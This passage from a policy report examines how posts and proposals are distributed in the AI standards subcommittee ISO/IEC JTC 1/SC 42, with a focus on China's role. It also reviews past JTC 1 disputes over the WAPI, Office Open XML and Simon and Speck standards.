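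Outsiders can do very little to check whether the people in the leading posts are neutral. Journalists are not allowed to attend meetings, and participants are not allowed to comment publicly on what others said there. If the committee manager records a meeting, the recording must be destroyed once the members have approved the minutes. These rules may help delegates compromise without embarrassment at home, but they also leave the other people at the meeting to do most of the work of enforcing neutrality. The duty to be neutral probably prevents open partisanship, but not a consistent preference for one side on small points.

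### Which countries hold the posts?

In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had five working groups and six active joint working groups, which it shares with other committees. Ireland held three of the eleven convenor posts on SC 42's side, for foundational standards, trustworthiness and AI in finance. Japan held two, for use cases and health. Five countries held one each: the United States (data), the United Kingdom (testing), Italy (functional safety), France (language processing) and Switzerland (conformity assessment). China convened WG 5, on computational approaches.

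The partner committees had named four convenors of their own for the joint groups, from Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. With these included, China had one of the 15 convenors, and the United States and the United Kingdom had two each. Both convenors of the joint group on testing were British.

China's share of these posts has changed little since the committee began. ISO/IEC JTC 1's officer lists show that Tangli Liu of China led the study group that became WG 5, and then led WG 5. Ning Sun, who had been the group's secretary, took over in 2022. China also once supplied a secretary for WG 4, the group on use cases, but Japan now holds that post.

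In four of the five working groups, every permanent convenor has come from the same country: the United States in WG 2, Ireland in WG 3, Japan in WG 4 and China in WG 5. The exception is WG 1, which passed from Canada to Ireland at the start of 2025. The groups were mostly allocated in 2018 and 2019, and most countries have kept theirs, so the fact that China leads only one is weak evidence of whether others have tried to exclude it.

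The United States has a much stronger position in the posts that control procedure. ISO lists ANSI as SC 42's secretariat and Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. ANSI is also the secretariat of JTC 1, which hears appeals against SC 42's decisions. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) chose Laura Lindsay of the United States as its next chair at its Chengdu plenary in November 2025, and ISO (2026) has confirmed her for 2027–2029. From January 2027, a Chinese appeal against SC 42's American chair would go to a committee with an American secretariat and an American chair. The committee's members would still decide the appeal, but China could reasonably doubt that the process was neutral.

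The project editors are spread more evenly across countries. The table counts the editors SC 42 reappointed at three of its October plenaries. A person with two documents counts twice.

| Country | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 2 |
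| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 27 |

China's share was between 7% and 9% in all three years. In 2024 it had as many entries as the United States and half as many as Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom. One of its two documents was a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, a subject fairly close to safety.

These lists leave out editors nominated for new projects. SC 42 backed or appointed 20 of them at its two plenaries in 2024, counting anyone who appears twice as two. Five were nominated from India, four from South Korea, and two each from China, Japan and the United States. Uganda and the OECD, which has no vote, had one each. So India's and South Korea's shares of the drafting were growing faster than China's, at least that year.

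American and Chinese editors can also work on the same document. In Seoul, SC 42 backed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors of a proposed standard on measuring the performance of AI systems, and no country objected. A similar arrangement for the Canadian standard would let each side see every change, though it might also let either side delay the text.

### How much influence do the posts give?

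Small differences in wording can change how strict a standard is. The Canadian draft might require developers to test whether a model gives a novice "significant" help, or whether it gives any measurable help. It might require testing with the model's safeguards switched off, or only with them on. The editor would often suggest the wording, and the convenor would decide how long to discuss it. If the experts agreed, the convenor or project leader could propose skipping the committee draft. A country without an expert in the group might then not study the text until the enquiry ballot.

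Several checks limit this influence. The editor answers to the group, and national bodies can comment on the draft or force a discussion of it. In 2024, SC 42 decided that if a comment meeting runs out of time for an issue that needs a national response, the convenor must give national bodies at least four weeks to reply. The text then still has to pass the ballots.

These checks work much better for large changes than for small ones. If an editor deleted the threshold, the Canadians would notice at once and could ask other countries to help restore it. But if a change in the test conditions made the threshold almost impossible to reach, perhaps only a few specialists would notice. Countries may not send those specialists, because most of SC 42's work has nothing to do with pathogens or dangerous capabilities. The fewer countries that do, the more the result depends on whoever leads the discussion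 and controls the draft.

For a frontier safety standard, the project's convenor and editor probably matter more than the chair. As of September 2025, neither China nor the United States held the convenorship of SC 42's testing or trustworthiness groups, the two most likely to get such a project. The American posts are more useful for deciding when a draft moves forward and how the committee handles objections. China's convenorship gives it influence over WG 5's documents, but little over a safety text in another group. There it would have to rely on its experts, comments and vote, as most countries do.

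### Two decisions due by the end of 2027

SC 42 will need a new chair unless ISO and IEC make an exception, because nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. By the end of 2027 Diab will have exceeded that limit, whether the count starts with his appointment in 2017 or with SC 42's final ratification in 2018. Even if the official count starts later, he has little or no time left. An exception would need permission from the chief executives or management boards.

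Twelve months before a chair's term ends, the central office asks the secretariat whether it will nominate a new candidate or propose an extension. It is due to ask this about SC 42 at the end of December 2026. At its May plenary, JTC 1 named future chairs for two other subcommittees, SC 7 and SC 34, but not for SC 42. A successor can serve as chair-elect for up to a year to learn the job before taking over.

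ANSI will nominate the chair. ISO/IEC encourage but do not require secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. If ANSI has nobody in mind, it may open a 12-week call for nominations. China has the same advantage in committees where it holds the secretariat, and ISO recently approved SAC's nominees to chair committees on steel wire ropes and lithium.

China can vote against ANSI's candidate in JTC 1. If all 25 P-members listed in São Paulo voted, nine votes against would reject the nomination. ANSI would still hold the power to nominate, so opponents could keep rejecting candidates but could not install their own. A candidate from a country that both sides trust might resolve such a dispute. SC 42 could also appoint a Chinese vice-chair if the chair and committee manager proposed one and two-thirds of the P-members voting agreed. A vice-chair can have substantial duties but cannot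 take over the chair's responsibilities, including judging consensus.

The other decision is who serves as convenor. Under the 2026 rules, the committee manager must invite other candidates before each convenor's term ends and keep the call open for at least six weeks. If more than one person stands, the committee chooses between them. If it has combined the call with a vote on a known candidate and someone else comes forward, it holds another six-week ballot. The candidate with the most votes wins, which could take as few as 17 of 49 votes if there are three candidates.

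The terms of the convenors of the groups on foundational standards, trustworthiness, use cases and testing end in 2027, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. China could put forward candidates for all four posts, including the two that matter most for frontier safety. It would have to win over other countries' national bodies, and sitting convenors can stand for any number of further terms. China's own post will also be open to competition when its term ends. If nobody stands against the existing convenors, each country will probably keep the group it has.

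## How large is China's part in SC 42, and what does it propose?

By its own count, China had led 11 SC 42 documents by December 2025, about 11% of the committee's published and active work. Most cover data, computing or measurement, and only two are closely related to safety.

### How China prepares its positions

SAC casts China's vote, but a mirror committee, SAC/TC 28/SC 42, does the preparation. A mirror committee is a country's own counterpart to an international committee, and other active countries have them too. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute, runs the Chinese committee's secretariat. The parent committee, TC 28, mirrors most of JTC 1 and works under the joint guidance of China's market regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).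 Some of the same people work at several levels. Fan Kefeng, CESI's vice president, is also secretary general of TC 28, and he led the Chinese delegation to JTC 1's Chengdu plenary.

The mirror committee is much larger than its work on SC 42 would require, because it also writes China's domestic AI standards. It had 14 working groups in December 2023 and 27 by July 2025, when SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 62 expert members and 602 member companies. Ten of the twelve groups it created in 2024 deal with AI in particular industries. Another group adopts SC 42's standards for use in China, prepares Chinese proposals and follows standards bodies in the United States and Europe.

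China's national standards body, SAC, follows every vote in SC 42, paying particular attention to effects on China, according to SESEC's *Report on the Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023). China's mirror committee also picks drafts to watch in each SC 42 group. In the joint group on testing, it chose one document on testing AI systems and another on verifying and validating them. SC 42's October 2024 list shows editors from South Korea and India for these two, so a count of China's own projects misses some of the drafts that matter to China.

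Companies supply much of the technical knowledge. Alibaba Cloud staff contribute to SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI and are the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Huawei and Alibaba Cloud help lead a national project to grade how well companies use AI. These firms compete with each other and sell abroad, so their interests may differ from one another's and from the ministry's. It isn't clear from the outside who decides China's vote when they disagree.

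China also has a practical reason to care about what SC 42 publishes, because SAC requires the mirror committee, in principle, to adopt every suitable SC 42 standard as a Chinese one. The word "suitable" seems to leave the committee plenty of room to decline. By July 2025 the committee had adopted only two of the roughly 40 documents SC 42 had published, one on AI terminology and one on AI management systems.

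### The rewards for proposing standards

Chinese experts and companies can earn money and official credit by working on international standards. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that several levels of Chinese government subsidise standards work, with the highest payments and awards going to people and organisations that contribute to international standards. Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, but it based much of this part of the study on official Chinese documents.

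One of those documents is a form on which Chinese standards staff report their work to SAC. It asks for:

- the number of chairs, vice-chairs and secretaries they hold in ISO and IEC, and the number of registered experts;
- the number of international standards they led or took part in;
- the number of votes they were due to cast and the number they cast;
- the number of international meetings they attended, and how many people they sent.

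SAC therefore collects most of the figures that appear in announcements about China's growing role, and the people who supply them have an interest in making them large. A scheme like this rewards an easy proposal as much as a difficult one. According to Exovera, standards experts have complained that Chinese representatives often submit many low-quality proposals that don't solve real problems. The complaint concerns international standards bodies in general, and much of Exovera's study is about the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency where China is far more dominant than in ISO. An SC 42 proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and experts from five countries, which should stop some of the weakest.

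The pressure to propose more has continued. In 2023, SAC and MIIT both told the mirror committee that they hoped for more Chinese proposals, and the committee's international group listed the same aim in its 2025 plans.

### Experts and delegations

In December 2023, China had 85 registered experts in SC 42's groups. The mirror committee's secretariat announced plans to remove 42 of them for inactivity, and SESEC reported that very few of the experts were still active. Another 23 experts joined in 2024, and by July 2025 the total was 106. Adding 23 to the original 85 gives 108, so the secretariat either removed far fewer than 42 people or replaced nearly all of them with others besides those 23.

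The 106 are at most 13% of the more than 800 experts in SC 42. China's share of the people who do the drafting could be higher or lower, because other countries also have inactive experts on their lists. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* marks several people as giving "no further response".

How many groups China has experts in may matter more than how many experts it has. Chinese experts had places in about 90% of SC 42's groups in 2023, and in all 11 working groups and joint working groups by December 2025. China can now see drafts as they develop across the committee, including in the testing and trustworthiness groups, and a few experts are enough for this if they read the drafts.

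There appears to be no public count of how many people China sent to SC 42's plenaries from 2018 to 2026, or of how many the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan or India sent. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gives only a typical total attendance of about 250 people, half of them online. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported more than 350 experts at the 2025 plenary in New Delhi, while Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 at the next one, in October 2025.

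The best available figure is for SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1. China sent 29 experts to JTC 1's Chengdu plenary in November 2025, which more than 100 delegates attended, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. JTC 1's record lists 27 P-members at the meeting. If the total was only slightly above 100, the other 26 sent about three people each on average.

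A delegation of 29 is large by that standard, but China hosted the meeting, so its experts could attend without an international flight. We can't infer much from the figure about how many would travel to an SC 42 meeting in Europe or Australia. We also can't conclude that China outnumbers the United States or Japan at SC 42, because nobody has published those countries' delegation sizes.

### The eleven documents

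Exovera notes that ISO doesn't publish which country wrote or edited a standard. Outsiders rely on national bodies' claims and the names in committee records. SESEC's December 2025 summary of the mirror committee's own account of its work lists 11 SC 42 documents that Chinese experts had led or were leading.

| Document | Subject | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24372 | Overview of computational approaches for AI | Technical report | Published 2021 |
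| 4213 (first version) | Assessing how well machine learning models classify things | Technical specification | Published 2022 |
| 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | International standard | Published 2024 |
| 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International standard | Published 2024 |
| 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | Published 2024 |
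| 17903 | Overview of machine learning computing devices | Technical report | Published 2024 |
| 4213 (new version) | Measuring performance on four kinds of AI task | International standard | In development |
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Technical specification | In development |
| 25623 | Framework for describing machine learning models | International standard | In development |
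| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International standard | In development |
| 42112 | Making model training more efficient | Technical specification | In development |

SC 42's own records from 2024 support at least four of these claims. Its October resolutions list Chinese editors for 8200 and 5392 and back a Chinese nominee for 25623. Its April resolutions back a Chinese and an American co-editor for the new version of 4213. The evidence for the other seven is mainly China's own account. That account deserves some caution, because SESEC's report also names China as convenor of WG 2, the data group, but SC 42's officer list shows an American in the post.

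"Led" is also an imprecise word. The new 4213 counts as Chinese-led, but an American shares the editing, so the United States could equally claim it. SC 42's resolutions don't show which country had the idea for a document. They usually record that a working group recommended the proposal and name the person nominated to edit it. The editor's nationality is the best public evidence of who was behind a proposal, but it isn't proof.

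The next table sets these figures beside the totals for the whole committee, most of which date from September 2025.

| Measure | China | SC 42 | China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on a proposal | 1 | 49 | 2% | Formal power to approve or reject |
| Registered experts | 106 | More than 800 | At most 13% | People who may join the drafting, active or not |
| Editors reappointed in October 2024 | 2 | 27 | 7% | Who was keeping the text of existing projects at that date |
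| Published documents led | 6 | 40 | 15% | Past work, by China's own count |
| Active projects led | 5 | 61 | 8% | Current work, by China's own count |

China's share of SC 42's work has hardly changed in two years, although the number of documents it leads has nearly doubled. In December 2023, the mirror committee counted six Chinese-led documents, published or in development, and put them at 12% of SC 42's total. Two years later there were 11, but SC 42's programme had also roughly doubled, so the share was about 11%.

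### What is in the WG 5 programme?

WG 5 has a Chinese convenor, but that does not by itself show that its whole programme comes from China. The group's plan for the year from autumn 2025 covered five subjects: performance measurement, training efficiency, inference (running a model after its training), lightweight models and knowledge enhancement. Knowledge enhancement means giving a pretrained model access to organised information that it did not learn in training.

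China claims to lead three of the five projects, those on performance measurement, training efficiency and knowledge enhancement. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 backed a South Korean editor for the lightweight models proposal and launched a second ballot on it despite an American objection. The inference project isn't on China's list, and its editor does not appear in the 2024 resolutions.

The South Korean project on lightweight models and the Chinese-led specification on training efficiency nearly overlapped, because both concern ways to use less computing power. In October 2024, SC 42 excluded training efficiency from the scope of the South Korean project, with Canada and Germany abstaining. That left the subject free for the Chinese-led specification.

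China also has projects outside WG 5. The data quality standard and the framework for describing models, for example, belong to WG 2. Using WG 5's projects as a count of China's would leave out several Chinese projects and include a South Korean one.

Knowledge engineering is a recurring subject on China's list. The 2024 standard on knowledge engineering reference architecture describes the main parts of a system that collects, organises and uses knowledge. The knowledge enhancement project applies related ideas to pretrained models, and WG 5 wants to develop it into a series within three years. China has also worked on knowledge engineering at home and in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

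### SC 42 compared with China's other standards work

SC 42 accounts for a very small part of China's effort in international standards. China made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, almost 16% more than in 2024, and led 285 standards that the two organisations published that year, according to figures from the market regulator reported in 李 (2026), *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*. The proposals covered subjects from low-carbon energy to biotechnology. China's five unfinished SC 42 projects would make up only 1% of the proposals even if all five had been made in 2025, and at least two date from 2024.

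China is stronger in some other information technology committees than in SC 42. According to SESEC's July 2025 report on TC 28, China has proposed 57 new projects in JTC 1 since 2021 and has led 69 published standards there. Six of those standards, or 9%, came from SC 42. In SC 41, the JTC 1 subcommittee on the internet of things, China had led 17 of 85 published and unfinished documents, or 20%, nearly twice its share in SC 42. China also chairs SC 43, the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which JTC 1 set up in 2022.

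The same pattern shows up in AI standards outside JTC 1. Chinese officials claim to lead 78 international AI standards, and the 11 SC 42 documents are at most about a seventh of those. China has used the IEEE for several projects on large AI models, including one on distributed training and inference.

Membership figures can also make a country look more influential than it is. In November 2021, China was a P-member of 732 ISO committees, more than any other country, but it held only 68 secretariats, compared with 132 for Germany and 98 for the United States, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*. Of 100 committees on digital subjects, China belonged to all and ran the secretariats of seven. SESEC warned that participation does not necessarily lead to influence. The figures are five years old, but the warning also applies to counts of experts or proposals.

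### What people and proposals can buy

China's 106 experts don't give it any extra votes. Five countries must offer experts before a project can start, and China counts as only one of them, however many experts it offers. If China nominated 20 people for the Canadian proposal on biological weapons, Canada would still need four other countries to offer experts.

Attendance is more useful for getting work started. On the second day of the April 2024 plenary in Seoul, Srinivas Poosarla of India suggested a document on removing personal details from training data. SC 42 registered it as a preliminary work item that week and backed him as its editor, according to a delegate's report published by BIS. Six months later, SC 42 opened a ballot on turning it into a technical specification, despite an American objection. This took only one prepared delegate, and a group of 29 could have tried the same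 thing in several rooms at once.

China got similar results in Chengdu. The delegation reported that JTC 1 had set up a temporary group on neuromorphic computing (computing modelled on the brain) under a Chinese convenor, and would publish two trend reports that Chinese experts had led. JTC 1's own record confirms the group and the reports, which aren't standards. The group will recommend JTC 1's next steps on the subject, and its recommendations can determine what is proposed later.

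A sponsor also supplies the outline, chooses many of the terms and usually nominates the editor, so other countries have to argue for changes to an existing text. Exovera suggests that China's influence in emerging technologies may come less from the number of its standards than from their type, because China often works on overviews, reference architectures and other documents that later work builds on. The SC 42 list partly fits this pattern. Five of the 11 documents are overviews, frameworks or a reference architecture, though two of the five are only technical reports.

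SC 42 wants other committees to use some of these documents. In April 2024 it approved requests to identify 13 of them as horizontal, meaning relevant to many fields. Three of the 13 were Chinese-led: the data quality process, the knowledge engineering architecture and the overview of computing devices. A committee on medical devices or banking might then take its terms from them without considering which country wrote the first draft.

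When SC 42 decided in October 2024 to launch the ballot on China's framework for describing models, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, but the project went ahead. These objections are little evidence of rivalry with China. At the same meeting, four countries, including those two, opposed launching a ballot on a proposal about generative AI data with an Indian editor. Six months earlier, no country had objected to the performance standard with Chinese and American co-editors.

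China may also gain goodwill by doing useful work that other countries would rather not do. That could help it win votes later, but the public records don't show whether any country has returned such a favour.

### How close do the proposals come to safety?

New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, written around the time of SC 42's first meeting in Beijing, reported that the Chinese government wanted to advance global standards on the ethical and social issues that AI raises. But the documents China has led since then are mostly technical. A data quality standard may make a model more reliable, and a performance standard may show how often it makes mistakes, but neither would show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

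The two exceptions are the specification on controllability and the unfinished guidance on generative AI risks. Controllability means that a person or another system can intervene in what an AI system does. This matters for advanced AI, but the specification covers automated systems in general and isn't a test for the most capable models. Nothing in either document's title or place in SC 42's programme suggests that it sets a threshold at which a developer would have to add safeguards.

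The controllability specification, 8200, has already influenced other work. In April 2024, SC 42 changed the scope of ISO/IEC 42105, its guidance on human oversight of AI, to say that the document "extends" 8200. The editor of 42105 was Japanese, so a Chinese-led text became a starting point for another country's project on a safety subject. If the Canadian standard later referred to human oversight, it might inherit some of the same concepts. Their wording, not their origin, would determine whether they strengthened or weakened the standard.

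China's domestic standards programme covers safety more than its SC 42 proposals do. In October 2025 China published a national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, which grades levels of risk and draws on an existing SC 42 standard. The mirror committee is also preparing guidance on evaluating the alignment of large language models, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. These could become international proposals, because the committee plans to convert Chinese standards into international ones and take leading roles in AI governance and trustworthiness.

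The committee said in July 2025 that it would also promote its AI benchmarks abroad, including ways of evaluating artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A proposal on evaluating AGI would be much closer to frontier safety than anything on China's current list, because a test of general ability could help decide which models need stricter checks. WG 5's own plan also lists a "potential AGI related topic", but among work five or more years away.

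## What happened when national bodies fought over standards in JTC 1?

Older JTC 1 committees have had bigger fights than SC 42, and three of those fights are well documented. China tried to standardise its own Wi-Fi security protocol, Microsoft tried to standardise its office file format, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to standardise two ciphers. All three attempts depended on thresholds close to the ones SC 42 uses now. China and the NSA lost, and Microsoft won on its second attempt.

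### WAPI against 802.11i

Wi-Fi is based on a family of IEEE standards called 802.11. The early versions had serious security flaws, and two groups wrote competing fixes. IEEE wrote 802.11i, and a group that China's information ministry had set up in 2001 wrote the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI).

China first tried to impose WAPI by law. In November 2003 its regulators banned the manufacture, import and sale of wireless equipment that didn't comply, according to Gao's *WAPI* (2008). Foreign companies would have had to license the technology through one of eleven Chinese firms, many of them their competitors. After protests from chip makers and the US government, China suspended the requirement in April 2004 and agreed to take part in international work on the subject. Three months later it asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI. International approval would have made a future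 Chinese mandate easier to defend under trade law.

The two sides then spent more than a year fighting over procedure. At a meeting in Orlando in November 2004, three of China's five experts were missing because the United States had refused them visas. China obtained a special meeting near Frankfurt the following February, but the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds and the Chinese delegation walked out. InformationWeek reported that ISO had moved the proposal to a slower track. At another meeting in May 2005, participants agreed to consider both texts. Talks in Beijing on combining them failed in August, and in October both went to a ballot.

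The national bodies used the fast-track procedure, which skips the drafting stages and puts an existing standard directly to a vote. To pass, a draft needed the support of at least 75% of the votes cast and two-thirds of the JTC 1 P-members voting, excluding abstentions. This rule appears in the WAPI draft, ISO's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). An enquiry draft today faces in effect the same two tests.

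Voting ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, and both sides lobbied throughout. In a January letter, IEEE (2006) urged national bodies to approve 802.11i, reject WAPI, and then work on bringing WAPI technology into suitable international standards. InformationWeek reported that some national bodies complained about the pressure. Others complained about WAPI, because its developers had not disclosed some of the underlying algorithms and it seemed incompatible with existing equipment. Without the algorithms, nobody outside China could rule out a back door, a hidden weakness that lets its designer read encrypted data.

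WAPI got eight of 25 votes, according to ISO figures reported in NBC News' *Chinese wireless encryption system rejected*. Gao counts 30 countries voting, and InformationWeek put the support at 22%. The differences may come from how abstentions were counted, but WAPI fell far short of the required 75% on every count. On ISO's count, a majority of 17 voted against WAPI, when seven would have been enough to block it.

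The vote on 802.11i is better evidence of what China can block. China had strong reasons to stop the standard and five months to find allies. Gao reports 24 votes in favour out of 31. Even if the other seven were all against, that was 23% of the total, just under the quarter needed to block it. InformationWeek's figure of 86% in favour suggests a wider margin.

China did not accept the result. It appealed twice, walked out of the follow-up meeting and continued to support WAPI at home, where a decree of December 2005 had already directed government buyers to favour Chinese wireless technology. In October 2008 the China National Body argued for making WAPI a separate international standard and declared that China would not adopt 802.11i nationally. A year later it submitted WAPI again as a new work item, according to a reply from IEEE. China was still raising security concerns in August 2022,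 when ISO and IEC were adopting a newer edition of 802.11. It commented that the standard's method of moving an important key between machines was a security risk, and it also objected to the standard's references to other IEEE standards. IEEE (2022) proposed rejecting the objection to the references.

The other national bodies were able to block WAPI because of the fast-track threshold. China, at most, delayed 802.11i. ISO and IEC published it in July 2006, according to slides by Ellinger (2006), about 20 months after the Orlando meeting, and the procedural dispute probably accounts for much of that time. But the delay did the sponsors little harm, because IEEE had approved 802.11i in 2004 and manufacturers hadn't waited for ISO and IEC. By the time of the vote, IEEE estimated that over 200 million devices could use it.

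### Office Open XML

Microsoft developed the Office Open XML file format for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Ecma, an industry standards association, adopted it and sent it to JTC 1 through its fast-track process. ISO already had a standard for office documents, the Open Document Format. Google (2007), which used that format in its products, objected that Microsoft's format was incompatible with it. An online petition against the new standard collected more than 45,000 signatures, according to EDRi's *OOXML*.

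The ballot closed on 2 September 2007. National bodies from 104 countries could vote, including 41 P-members of JTC 1, according to the ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). The draft failed both tests. eWeek's *Microsoft Loses, Spins Open XML Vote* reported that only 53% of the P-members voting supported it, well short of the required two-thirds. Microsoft (2007) instead cited the support of 51 national bodies, or 74% of all the votes that counted.

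Both figures can be right. If 51 votes were 74% of the total, about 69 countries voted and 18 (26%) were against. One fewer vote against would have passed the one-quarter test. Support among P-members fell much further short of the required two-thirds. With only 18 votes against in total, at most about 38 P-members can have voted, and at most about 20 of them in favour. At least 30 of Microsoft's 51 supporters were therefore not P-members of JTC 1. The two-thirds test kept those countries from outvoting the P-members.

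The fast track gave Microsoft a second chance. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments with their votes, and delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to deal with them, an average of 700 a day. National bodies could then change their votes until 29 March. In the final count, 75% of P-member votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were against (ISO, 2008). If turnout was about the same, roughly eight of the 18 national bodies that had voted against no longer did.

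The opponents delayed the standard by almost seven months and got the text revised, but they didn't block it. "Dilution" doesn't describe this very well either, because many of the comments asked for corrections to the specification and Microsoft still got a full international standard. The rule letting national bodies change their votes after the comment meeting decided the outcome.

### Simon and Speck

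In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, block ciphers it had designed for devices with very little computing power. Block ciphers encrypt data in fixed-length blocks. In October 2014 the United States proposed adding Simon and Speck to an international standard on lightweight ciphers. The standard belongs to SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee, and was going through the ordinary committee process rather than the fast track.

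ISO had adopted another NSA design, Dual Elliptic Curve, in 2005, and two years later outside mathematicians showed that it could contain a back door. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had sought money to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. ISO withdrew its support for Dual Elliptic Curve. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers" (Menn, 2017, *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*).

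The dispute cut across the usual alliances. Four countries gave an opinion in the first consultation, in early 2015. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway objected. Japan and Israel later joined the opposition. A British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, though he told Reuters that trust in US government participants had disappeared.

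Two of the ciphers' designers edited the text, which gave the Americans one of the most important posts in drafting. The May 2015 consultation document dropped the question of whether the standard should include Simon and Speck. When experts later raised security concerns, the editors replied that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made. This kept the project moving for a while, but many experts still wanted a design rationale, a document explaining the designers' choices and the attacks they had tested. In April 2016 the working group's experts voted 16 to 8, with eight abstentions, for another working draft instead of a ballot.

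SC 27's national bodies eventually voted on three committee drafts.

| Ballot closed | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Another 26 national bodies abstained in the first ballot, bringing the total to 49, the same as the number of P-members in SC 42 in September 2025. If all of them had voted, opponents would have needed 17 votes to block the draft, but with the abstentions they needed only eight. The draft would have passed if one abstaining country had voted for it.

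The NSA made concessions to win over its critics. It had already removed the versions with 48-bit blocks in October 2016, and after the first ballot it dropped every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits. It also produced a 22-page paper on the design, but critics complained that the paper mostly cited outside research and contained little new about security. The narrower standard was arguably safer, because the versions removed were the most exposed to attack.

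The second ballot passed the two-thirds mark, but the ciphers had not reached the final stage of approval, although Reuters reported that they had. When the working group met in Berlin in October 2017, opponents asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. The group decided that there was still sustained opposition and circulated a third draft, which got one fewer vote in favour and one more against than the second.

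In Wuhan in April 2018, the working group's convenors asked the 16 countries present what to do next. Eight voted to cancel the project, four wanted a fourth draft and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation. The working group said in a statement that the decision reflected only how much confidence its members had in the ciphers, not a judgement on their security. The NSA's Neal Ziring still called them "good block ciphers with solid security", according to Tech Monitor.

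In this case, the opponents first delayed the proposal, then got its text narrowed, and finally blocked it. The consensus test mattered as much to the outcome as the vote count. SC 27 could have treated 68% as sufficient, but it didn't have to while several countries had a specific technical objection that the sponsor wouldn't answer.

The block applied only within SC 27. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO and IEC published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses and shops. NSA welcomed the standards in its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* and mentioned military supply chains among the uses. They came from SC 31, the JTC 1 subcommittee on automatic identification, where cryptographers probably have less influence than in SC 27. Ballots take long enough that work on these standards must have started before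 SC 27 cancelled its project.

SC 31 also accepted versions that the NSA had dropped in SC 27. The second edition of the Speck standard, which ISO (2026) published in March, includes block sizes of 64 and 96 bits, as does the new edition of the Simon standard (ISO, 2026). The NSA ended up with two international standards for its ciphers, though they cover a much narrower use than the general standard it had wanted.

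### Late joining and appeals in practice

Critics of Office Open XML complained that some countries had joined JTC 1 as P-members shortly before the first ballot closed to support Microsoft. The rules allowed this and still do. If the complaint was accurate, support among the longer-standing members was below 53%, and the newcomers' votes were still not enough to pass the draft.

With 30 P-member votes, 53% approval means 16 in favour and 14 against. To reach two-thirds, the sponsor would need either 12 new P-members, all voting yes, or four of the 14 opponents to switch. Some people expected more recruitment after the first ballot. In September 2007, Leenaars wondered in *ooXML*, a message to an Internet Society mailing list, how many countries would join before the February meeting (Leenaars, 2007). But at the second count, members could only reconsider votes already cast, so persuasion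 was the more useful tactic. The large swing among P-members suggests that it worked.

Countries appealed in two disputes and achieved little in either. China appealed over WAPI in April and May 2006, accusing IEEE of unethical conduct and asking ISO to postpone the announcement and analysis of the result. The Chinese group behind WAPI said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. ISO held the follow-up meeting in Prague in June anyway, and 802.11i came out the next month.

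Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Office Open XML. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals in August 2008. ISO and IEC couldn't publish the standard while the appeals were pending, and it didn't appear until November, almost eight months after the vote. The appeals delayed Microsoft but didn't change the result.

China's two walkouts over WAPI had different results. After the February 2005 walkout, which came before any ballot, a new meeting agreed to consider WAPI alongside 802.11i. The Prague walkout gained China nothing and may have lost it an opportunity. Countries that had voted against a fast-track text could still change their votes in Prague, according to minutes from IEEE (2006), and Gao reports that most ISO members wanted the two technologies brought together. IEEE repeated its offer to cooperate. *China Walks Out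 of Encryption Meeting* (Hawke, 2006) reports that the Chinese delegation left on the first day and told the state news agency that it was "meaningless" to stay.

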